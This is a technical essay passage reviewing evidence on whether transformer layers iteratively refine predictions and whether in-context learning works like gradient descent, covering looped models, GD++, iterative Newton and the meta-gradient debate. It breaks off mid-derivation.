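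Nearly all these changes are smaller than one standard error. The printed errors probably overstate the uncertainty, since the looped and unlooped models answered the same questions, but the gains are still small. As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the effect of the loop with random noise of equal size. This usually left accuracy slightly below the baseline, so the extra pass seems to contribute something better than noise. They take this as confirmation that layers refine the prediction. A more cautious reading is that a few middle layers tolerate a diluted second pass and occasionally benefit from it, as the last block of ResNet-110 did when Jastrzębski and colleagues scaled down its output.

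### Models trained to loop

Looping works much better when the model was trained with it. In the usual design, a few ordinary layers process the input, a shared core runs several times, and a few more ordinary layers produce the prediction. Many versions also feed the processed input into the core again on each pass. That would suit gradient descent on examples in the prompt, which needs the data at every step. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent models of this kind. Some, including Huginn and Ouro, were trained with loops from the start, and others were converted from ordinary language models.

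Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model runs its whole stack of layers four times. On most benchmarks the two matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Looping mainly saves memory, because running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 5.6 billion once.

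Ouro is trained to make a prediction after every pass, so any fall in loss from one pass to the next is partly a result of that training. Zhu and colleagues report that extra passes reduce the loss up to some depth, after which the gains diminish. They also trained a gate to continue to another pass if the previous one lowered the loss on a token by clearly more than 0.005, and to stop otherwise.

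The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but looping helped on tasks that combine several facts. This gain is not necessarily evidence that the passes improve a single estimate, because a shared core can also combine facts across passes. To answer a question about the birthplace of someone's mother, it could look up the mother on one pass and her birthplace on the next.

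A smaller experiment shows more clearly where repetition stops helping. Aleksandrov, Kurmanji and colleagues (2025), in *Abbie*, trained models with 200 and 350 million parameters to run their core twice, then tested them with up to eight passes. For the 200-million model, the loss on text was lowest at the two passes used in training, and for the 350-million model at four. The larger model's benchmark scores kept rising or levelled off (in percent):

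| Passes through the core | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 48.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 49.0 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 34.5 | 28.0 | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 51.3 | 27.6 |
| Ordinary transformer | 32.5 | 26.0 | 48.2 | 20.0 |

Guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA, so only the looped model learned anything measurable there. But Aleksandrov and colleagues trained the larger model only once, and eight passes through a 20-layer core use far more computation than the ordinary transformer.

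If each pass were a step down the output loss, the loss should keep falling or level off, but in this model it rose after the fourth pass while the answers still improved slightly. The hidden state had not settled after 32 passes in a variant that relied on the residual connections already inside the core. It settled only in a second variant, which had an additional residual connection around the whole core. It probably did not settle where the loss is lowest, because the loss was already rising by the eighth pass.

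Other looped models also do best near the depths at which they were trained. Aleksandrov and colleagues say that Huginn, which was trained with a random number of passes, stops improving at around the average number used in training. Several of the newer designs in *Loop the Loopies!* are meant to extend this range, for example by constraining how the core changes the hidden state or by stopping at random depths during training.

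How much is a repeated layer worth compared with a new one? Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, answered this with 116 training runs. All their models applied 20 layers to each token, but some did so by running a smaller core two, four or eight times. They calculated an effective number of parameters,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = N_{\mathrm{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\mathrm{rec}}$$

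where $N_{\mathrm{rec}}$ counts the parameters in the shared core, $N_{\mathrm{once}}$ counts the rest, and $r$ is the number of passes. If a repeated layer were as good as a new one, $\varphi$ would be 1. If repetition added nothing, it would be 0. The measured value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes through a core are worth about 1.9 separate cores and eight are worth about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

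As in ResNet-110, sharing weights makes the model worse, which suggests that the middle layers of an ordinary model benefit from doing different things instead of repeating one gradient step. But $\varphi$ also depends on how the loop is built and trained. Schwethelm and colleagues raised it to 0.65 by giving the loop several parallel residual streams, and it fell to 0.38 when they trained only the last few passes directly, a common way to save computation. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the limits of current methods for training loops.

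### Whether harder problems get more steps

An iterative method usually needs more steps on a harder problem. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it could finish easy problems early or barely use some layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for such differences in Llama and Qwen models, using mathematics problems of graded difficulty and questions that require chaining several facts. For each problem, they computed the average depth of the layers that mattered most to later computations, and found that it did not increase with difficulty. When they erased individual tokens at each layer in arithmetic problems, all of the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, including those needed only for later steps of the calculation.

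*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, by Alicia Curth and colleagues, reports more mixed evidence from tests on short family stories. A story might state that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must name Elizabeth's relationship to Michael. Each story required combining two to ten relations. The answer was always a single token, which avoided the averaging over long answers that Csordás and colleagues had done.

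Curth and colleagues used the logit lens and found that in most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. They also swapped hidden states between two versions of a story that differed in one relation, to see at which layer information about that relation moved to other tokens. This generally started at an earlier layer in longer stories, so the models used more layers to combine information.

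Later layers did not always improve the answer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, accuracy on ten-relation stories reached 50% when the lens was applied to intermediate layers, but the final accuracy was 10%. The model often output a blank to fill in, perhaps because the stories did not use the prompt format it was trained on.

The differences became clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they adjusted all the weights, correct answers appeared in later layers for harder stories. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training. When they adjusted only the attention layers, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, but answers emerged in the lens at about the same depth whatever the difficulty.

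Composition predicts that models will use more depth for longer chains, since each relation has to be combined with the result of the previous ones. Refinement could produce the same delay if harder stories needed more correction. The fully trained models' failure on longer stories fits composition better. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had none left for further steps, whereas a refining network that ran out of layers should still have a reasonable draft answer.

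Pretraining may discourage ordinary models from using depth this way. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, using both ordinary transformers and a design that shares its layers. All of them used more layers for later steps of a calculation. They also used more of their depth on the answers when training did not require them to predict the questions as well, whose text is unpredictable. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic changed little. The comparison rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by hand.

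## Small transformers trained on regression problems

The implicit-learner account applies only to prompts that contain examples. Researchers have tested it mainly on small transformers trained only on regression, so it remains unclear what pretrained language models do. Each training prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ generated by a new random linear function, followed by an input whose label the transformer must predict. Since the function changes with every prompt, the transformer has to infer it from the pairs.

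The claim that such a transformer learns by gradient descent can mean that weights implementing gradient descent exist, that training finds them, or that gradient descent describes the trained model better than any other algorithm. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues proved that such weights exist for a simplified transformer and showed that training finds them when the model has a single layer. It is still an open question which algorithm best describes deeper and more realistic models.

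### A gradient step as a change to the labels

A transformer's own weights stay fixed during a forward pass, so it has no obvious place to keep the changing weights of a small model. Von Oswald and colleagues solved this by changing the data instead. For the linear model $y = Wx$ and the squared error averaged over $N$ examples, with a factor of one half, a gradient step of size $\eta$ adds

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^\top$$

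to the weights. The loss after the step is

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert (W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\rVert^2$$

The right side is the loss of the old model on new labels, $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. Changing the labels this way therefore leaves the same errors as adding $\Delta W$ to the weights. If $W$ is zero, the new labels are the old labels minus the updated model's predictions.

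An attention layer can make this change. Suppose each token holds one pair, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. The layer multiplies each token by three matrices to get a key $k_j$, a query $q_j$ and a value $v_j$. In standard attention, a softmax function turns the dot products between a token's query and all the keys into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention uses the dot products directly, and a projection matrix $P$ scales the result:

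$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j)$$

Von Oswald and colleagues chose the matrices

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}I$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and drop the label, so the dot product is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix computes the current error, $Wx_i - y_i$, and puts it in the label's position. The layer therefore performs the gradient step by adding $-\Delta W x_j$ to each label. The final token, whose label is unknown, starts with $-Wx$ in the label's position and ends with $-(W+\Delta W)x$, the new prediction with its sign reversed.

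For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with $W = 0$ and a step size of 0.1. The gradient step gives $\Delta W = 0.05 \times (2\times1 + 4\times2) = 0.5$. The labels become 1.5 and 3, and the prediction at $x = 3$ is 1.5. In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2, the final token's query is 3, and the values are −2 and −4. The sum is $-2\times3 - 4\times6 = -30$. Multiplying it by 0.05 and reversing the sign gives 1.5, the same prediction as the gradient step.

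A second layer with the same weights uses the labels 1.5 and 3 to move the prediction to 2.625, the same value a second gradient step would give. The labels hold the remaining error, so the layers do not need to store $W$.

This construction assumes that each input and its label share a token. When they are separate tokens, an earlier layer has to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues compared this mechanism to induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text.

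### What training finds in one layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on prompts with ten pairs and compared it with a linear model after one gradient step. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* reports that both losses settled at about 0.20 and the predictions became the same. The models' sensitivities (the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the final input) also matched, and the cosine between them reached 1. For a linear model, the sensitivity is its weight vector. The match held for prompts with 5 to 50 pairs and for inputs outside the training range.

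Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved a corresponding theorem. For one linear attention layer and Gaussian inputs, the lowest possible training loss belongs to weights that perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which makes the step longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$ and the prompt has $n$ examples, the best multiplier for that direction is

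$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With two directions of variance 4 and 1 and 100 examples, the multipliers are about 0.24 and 0.94, close to the inverse variances of 0.25 and 1. With five examples, they are about 0.17 and 0.45, so the layer takes a smaller step when there is little data. If all directions have the same variance, the multipliers are equal and the step is ordinary gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues note that a paper published shortly after theirs proved that training by gradient descent reaches this optimum.

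The forum post is suspicious of the one-layer result because it considers linear attention equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. That is not quite right, since the layer multiplies entries from different tokens together, but one layer can indeed do very little. When the final token's label position holds zero, the layer's output there is a sum of products, each combining one number from that token with two from an example. If every label changed sign, the right answer would change sign too, but products that contain no label or two labels would stay the same. On random functions those products only add noise. The useful ones sum to

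$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x$$

for some matrix $A$. This is one preconditioned gradient step from $W = 0$, whatever $A$ is, so training only has to choose $A$. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, only the step size is left to learn. The perfect match of the sensitivities was therefore close to inevitable.

The formula also describes a vote in which each example contributes its label in proportion to its similarity to the new input. A first step from zero has no earlier estimate to correct, so gradient descent can't be distinguished from such a vote on the basis of that step alone. A single step also solves the problem poorly. When a prompt has ten examples in ten dimensions, the best single step leaves 52% of the average squared error, according to a formula from Ahn and colleagues, even though ten noiseless examples determine the function completely.

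### Deeper linear models and GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained models with several linear attention layers, either with separate weights or with one layer applied repeatedly. These models reached a lower loss than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and their sensitivities no longer matched those of gradient descent. A modified algorithm, which von Oswald and colleagues called GD++, restored the match. In addition to updating the labels, each layer changes the inputs:

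$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is a number that von Oswald and colleagues tuned to fit the trained model.

According to the forum post, GD++ gives the researchers free variables to adjust until the results fit, and it is unclear why GD++ should appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Tuning does make a match easier, but GD++ adds only one parameter, which gives little freedom to match predictions across many prompts. One-layer models show no sign of GD++ because changing the inputs can only help later layers. Ahn and colleagues note that in their version, the last layer's change to the inputs does not affect the training loss.

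GD++ also speeds up gradient descent by making the spread of the inputs more even across directions. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step small enough for the first direction is too small for the second. Suppose $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, which measure the spread of the inputs in two directions. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the transformation multiplies the inputs by 0.6 in the first direction and by 0.9 in the second. The eigenvalues become 1.44 and 0.81, and their ratio falls from 4 to 1.8. With the best step size in each case, a gradient step leaves 60% of the error before the transformation and 28% after it. The transformation therefore acts as a preconditioner computed from the prompt itself. A commenter on the post noted that GD++ closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression. Each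 gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the summed squared error multiplies the remaining error in the weights by the same matrix, $I - \gamma XX^\top$.

Ahn and colleagues derived this algorithm from the training loss. They proved that the loss of a multi-layer linear transformer has critical points, where its slope is zero or arbitrarily small, at weights that combine preconditioned steps with a GD++ change to the inputs. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, these weights implement GD++ itself. They then trained three-layer models on five-dimensional problems with unequal variances. The loss approached zero, and the weights approached the predicted ones in five runs.

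This is weaker support than the one-layer theorem. A critical point need not be the best solution, and Ahn and colleagues proved that the loss can have several critical points. They also fixed many of the weights at zero, so a layer could only transform the inputs and take a preconditioned step. The experiment therefore shows which algorithm training finds within this family, but not whether training would arrive at the family without the restriction. Von Oswald and colleagues did not impose this restriction, so their match with GD++ is better evidence that it would.

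In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied linear transformers whose layers share the same weights. With two layers and two-dimensional inputs, the best preconditioner just rescales the gradient if the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates the gradient if there are 15 or more.

Adding a rotated copy of the gradient to each step can reduce the error faster. Suppose the inputs in a prompt have variances of 1.2 and 0.8 along two perpendicular directions. A gradient step of size 1 multiplies the error by −0.2 in the first direction and by 0.2 in the second, so two steps leave 4% of the error in each direction. If each step also adds the gradient rotated by 90 degrees and scaled by 0.204, two steps remove the error almost completely. The first step moves partly at right angles to the gradient, so measuring how well each layer's update aligns with the gradient would understate how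 well the two layers work together.

### Which solution larger transformers reach

Most of these results concern attention without softmax. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) worked at about the same time as von Oswald and colleagues but trained standard transformers, with softmax attention and the usual small networks between attention layers. They also proved that, with suitable weights, a fixed number of layers can perform a gradient step on one example, or update a ridge regression solution to include one more example. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Since a transformer can implement more than one algorithm, proving that it can run gradient descent gives no reason to expect gradient descent over the alternatives.

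On eight-dimensional problems without noise, a trained 16-layer model closely matched ordinary least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest squared error. When the prompt had too few examples to determine the function, the model's predictions matched those of the smallest weight vector that fitted them. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the labels, the model switched to ridge regression with the penalty that is optimal for that amount of noise:

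$$\hat w = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true weights. This is also the Bayesian estimate, so on these problems Xie and colleagues' explanation of in-context learning makes the same predictions as a well-tuned learning algorithm.

The algorithm that best matched the model varied with depth. For one-layer models it was a single gradient step, although the match was poor. For models with two to four layers it was ridge regression, and for those with eight or more it was least squares.

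Gradient descent alone could produce this sequence, although it looks like a switch between algorithms. When gradient descent starts from zero, it converges to the smallest weight vector that fits the data, and stopping it early shrinks the solution much as a ridge penalty does. Akyürek and colleagues compared the models with one gradient step on all the examples and with one pass through the examples individually, but not with several steps on all of them. Their results show which function the models compute, but not how they compute it.

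To identify the method the models used, the researchers trained probes, small networks that try to recover a chosen quantity from the hidden states. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This order is consistent with both gradient descent and a direct solution, since both use $X^\top y$. But nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, whereas both constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. The models also came close to ridge regression on eight-dimensional problems with hidden states of only 16 numbers. The construction in the ridge regression proof needs space for an 8-by-8 matrix, so the trained models probably use a method that needs less space.

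### Iterative Newton as a rival

The rate at which the error falls from layer to layer is more informative than the final answer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used it to argue against gradient descent. Their alternative is iterative Newton, which gradually improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

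$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k,\qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5, $X^\top y$ is 10 and the solution is $w = 2$. The table compares the two algorithms, both starting from $w = 1$, which corresponds to $M_0 = 0.1$. Gradient descent uses a step size of 0.2.

| Updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
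| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each update. Newton's method squares the relative error, so 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. In general, the number of gradient steps needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. For Newton's method, the number of steps grows only as $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

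In this example, three Newton updates give exactly the same answer as seven gradient steps from the same starting point. A prediction read from a single layer may therefore fit both algorithms, so researchers have to measure how much progress each layer makes to tell them apart.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 20-dimensional regression problems with up to 40 examples. For each layer, they fitted a new linear readout and found how many Newton iterations or gradient descent steps produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers changed little because the model had already reached the least-squares solution.

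They then made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving half of the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and choosing new directions for every prompt. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. Because the directions changed, no preconditioner fixed during training, like the one in Ahn and colleagues' one-layer theorem, could have suited all the prompts.

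This is strong evidence against one ordinary gradient step per layer. The separate readouts are a weakness, since predictions read from later layers tend to improve in any network, but that would not explain such a steep rate. The evidence does not single out Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method that uses information about curvature, also advanced in step with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature.

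Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can perform $k$ Newton iterations. Of the eight extra layers, three prepare the data and five read out the prediction. A 12-layer model built this way would complete only four iterations, but the trained model matched 21. The proof also uses a different kind of attention from the trained model. It shows that transformers can converge at Newton's rate, but the trained model must do so in a different way.

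GD++ further weakens the contrast between gradient descent and Newton's method. After $k$ steps, ordinary gradient descent has used powers of $S$ up to roughly $k$, while Newton has used powers up to $2^{k+1}-1$. GD++ also builds up high powers quickly. Each layer replaces the inputs with a cubic function of themselves, so after $k$ layers they are polynomials of degree $3^k$ in the original inputs. Fu and colleagues note in a footnote that later work found a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton by approximating the inverse implicitly and converges at a second-order rate. The convergence results therefore do not rule out every algorithm that researchers have described as a form of gradient descent.

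LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, learned the same task less well. Their predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and the LSTMs fitted recent examples better than early ones. A network can therefore learn from examples in a prompt without its layers acting as successive steps of an algorithm.

### Solving the problem directly

A transformer might also skip the iteration. With one input variable and no constant term, the least-squares slope is

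$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The direct solution to one-variable linear regression without an intercept divides the sum of xy by the sum of x² to get the slope. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope is 10/5 = 2. Linear attention can compute both sums but cannot divide one by the other. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) showed that a transformer can approximate the direct solution using layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the hidden state by its own spread. In one experiment, a trained transformer mainly used this method.

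In that result, training produced a method other than gradient descent, but the conditions favoured that outcome. Hagiwara trained the model to output the least-squares estimate itself and penalised the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push many of them to zero. One-variable regression is also unusually easy to solve directly, because with more variables the division becomes a matrix inversion. In November 2026, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* gave a similar construction for masked attention, in which a token can use only the tokens before it.

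### Softmax attention and classification

Most transformers use softmax attention, which matches gradient descent on a linear model less closely. Each softmax attention component, or head, outputs a weighted average of its values. If the values are the labels 2 and 4 and the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the average is 3.9 when the query is 3 and just under 4 when the query is 6, whereas a linear model's prediction would double. Subtracting one head's output from another's can make the response more nearly linear. Ahn and colleagues note that softmax models in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues generally needed more heads to perform as well as models with linear attention.

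The match in those experiments was correspondingly weaker. According to the forum post, the sensitivities of softmax models never fully agreed with those of gradient descent, although in one case the cosine similarity between them came close to 1. Agreement was also incomplete for nonlinear regression, where a small network (an MLP) transformed the inputs before linear attention. There, gradient descent would train only a linear model on the MLP's features.

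Softmax attention gets closer to linear attention as prompts get longer. With Gaussian inputs, for example, a softmax-weighted average over very many inputs is proportional to the query. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the long-prompt limit to extend known results about training linear attention on regression to softmax attention. The extension is less informative about short prompts, where the average depends heavily on a few examples.

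The forum post asked whether softmax attention could be written as a gradient update. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) found a way to do this for classification. Their prompts contained points on a sphere, each labelled with the class whose hidden vector was nearest. They first showed that one gradient step from zero on the usual classification loss gives each class a score for the query point $x$ proportional to $\sum_i x_i^\top x$, where the $x_i$ are the examples of that class. Linear attention can compute this score.

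They then replaced the dot product $x_i^\top x$ with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. The result is a step of kernel gradient descent, which trains a linear model on features that the kernel defines implicitly. With a kernel that falls off with distance, all inputs of length 1, and a step size that depends on the prompt, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = a\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

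where $a$ sets the overall scale and $\sigma$ the width of the kernel. This is what a softmax attention layer computes. The numerator comes from the gradient step, and the denominator makes the step smaller when many examples lie close to the new point.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that trained one-layer linear and softmax models behaved like the corresponding gradient steps. The softmax model did better than the linear one on difficult versions of the task, and this advantage depended on both the shape of the kernel and the variable step size.

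This is a loose form of gradient descent because the step size depends on the point being classified. Normally a learner takes a step once and then applies the resulting model to any new point. The formula is easier to read as a vote among nearby examples, in which each class's score is its share of the total weight. Dragutinović and colleagues mention a resemblance to non-parametric methods, which predict from stored examples instead of fitting a fixed set of weights. As with linear attention, the match with gradient descent also comes partly from the design, since a single softmax layer has only two effective numbers to learn on this task.

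A result for several layers would be harder to explain as a vote. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies softmax transformers in which each layer has its own weights. The transformers must output the weight vector of a logistic regression model, which predicts one of two classes. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so the steps don't shrink as the gradient does. After the first step, each gradient depends on how well the current regression weights classify the examples, so a layer that takes a later step has to use the result of earlier layers.

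## Few-shot prompting compared with fine-tuning

Researchers trained the small transformers in the regression studies specifically to learn from examples. Developers train GPT models to predict text, yet these models also improve when the prompt contains solved examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT models do this by gradient descent too. In their account, examples in the prompt have much the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the network's own attention layers on them. This goes further than the implicit-learner account of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the layers train only a small separate model held in the activations.

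### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The argument starts with a linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$. Gradient descent changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i\,x_i'^\top$$

where $x_i'$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input, the trained layer computes

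$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x)$$

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query. Suppose $W_0 = 1$ and training used one input, 2, with an error signal of 0.5. The weight becomes 2, so an input of 3 gives 6. The old weight gives 3 and linear attention adds 0.5 × (2 × 3) = 3, which also makes 6.

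Dai and colleagues ran this rewriting backwards. Let $X'$ hold the hidden states of the example tokens and $X$ those of the question's own tokens. Without the softmax, the attention output for a query $q$ is

$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the layer would apply if the prompt contained no examples, and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is the change the examples make to it. The values $W_Vx_i'$ take the place of the error signals, so Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients".

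The rewriting depends on dropping the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1. With the softmax in place, if the examples' scores before normalization total three times those of the question's own tokens, adding the examples cuts the contribution of the question's tokens to a quarter of what it was. The examples therefore also change the part that is supposed to represent the initial weights. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that standard attention may be more complex than their approximation.

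### A gradient of which function?

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raised a more basic objection: "Of what function is the meta-gradient a gradient?" In real training, the error signal depends on how far the output was from its target, but the value $W_Vx_i'$ depends only on the token's hidden state. The rewriting also works for any matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$, including random ones. In the regression construction, by contrast, the value matrix computes an error and the layer lowers a known loss.

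One can always invent a function for the update to descend. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that any change $G$ to a weight matrix is a gradient step of size $h$ on the linear loss

$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\operatorname{trace}(G^\top W)$$

This loss has no minimum and keeps falling as long as $W$ moves in the direction $G$. Calling the update gradient descent on such a loss therefore gives no information about the task. To support Dai and colleagues' claim, the loss would have to measure something like error on the examples.

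Dherin and colleagues also found a rewriting that keeps the softmax. In a transformer block, attention produces an output $a$, which goes to a small network whose first layer has weights $W$. If adding examples changes $a$ to $a'$, then removing the examples and changing the weights by

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

gives the same result. (This version ignores residual connections, which their full theorem includes.) The equality is exact, but the update depends on the question. Suppose $W = 3$ and the examples change $a$ from 2 to 4 for one question and from 1 to 1.5 for another. The first question needs a weight of 6 and the second a weight of 4.5. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions.

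A fixed version of this update worked poorly in a pretrained model. Skianis and Likas wrote one into Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for six tasks such as giving antonyms and capitals (*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, 2026). Average accuracy was 13%, compared with 89% when the prompt contained 16 examples. Skianis and Likas tuned only the layer and the size of the update, so a better version may exist. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to more token positions and blocks, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

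In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), Kaneko and Baldwin made a similar argument about prompts that contain earlier answers with their scores. They constructed attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their rewards, as the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention to an answer correlated strongly with its score, and the outputs shifted toward high-scoring answers, but a model that just imitated the best answers would also behave this way.

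### How Dai and colleagues measured the similarity

Dai and colleagues drew their main evidence from experiments on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks, four of them about the sentiment or subjectivity of sentences, and put up to 32 examples in the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the same examples, in the same order and format, with one gradient step per example. They updated only the matrices that produce keys and values.

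The researchers presented the examples, their order and the focus on attention as properties that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning share, but according to the forum post, they had built these similarities into the experiment. The measurements of predictions and activations provide independent evidence.

Fine-tuning and prompting changed accuracy by very different amounts. On SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Dai and colleagues found that prompting also corrected most of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, averaged over the tasks. But a method that gets most questions right will get most of any such set right. On SST2, prompting corrected 91.8% of these questions in the smaller model, slightly below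 its 92.7% accuracy on the whole test. Dai and colleagues did not report prompting's accuracy on all the questions that the model originally got wrong, which would be a fair baseline.

For the activations, they recorded each layer's attention output at the last token in three conditions: without examples, with examples, and after fine-tuning. They normalized these outputs to equal length and subtracted the output without examples from each of the other two. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with almost zero for random changes.

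They also compared how strongly the last token attended to the question's tokens. In the smaller model, the cosine similarity between the attention scores with and without examples was already 0.338 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.442. Finally, they ranked the example tokens by how much attention each received, and separately by how well each token's query matched the last token's query. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. This is weak support for gradient descent, because both rankings reflect the similarity between tokens and neither uses an error signal.

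Useful applications of the idea do not settle the question either. Dai and colleagues added a decaying sum of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the extra term also favours recent tokens, and earlier research had found that favouring them helps language modelling. In *Iterative Vectors* (2025), Liu and Deng extracted "meta-gradients" from the activations of four models and used them to steer the models toward a task. The improvement they report shows that these activation changes contain useful information about the task, whether or not the changes are gradients.

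### Random updates and untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the experiments and found that the normalization had inflated the similarity. Let $z$ be the attention output without examples. Suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, each with squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. In high dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are nearly perpendicular to one another, so

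$$\lVert z+r\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + 3\lVert z\rVert^2 = 4\lVert z\rVert^2$$

and the new outputs are twice as long as the old one. After normalization, the change due to prompting is

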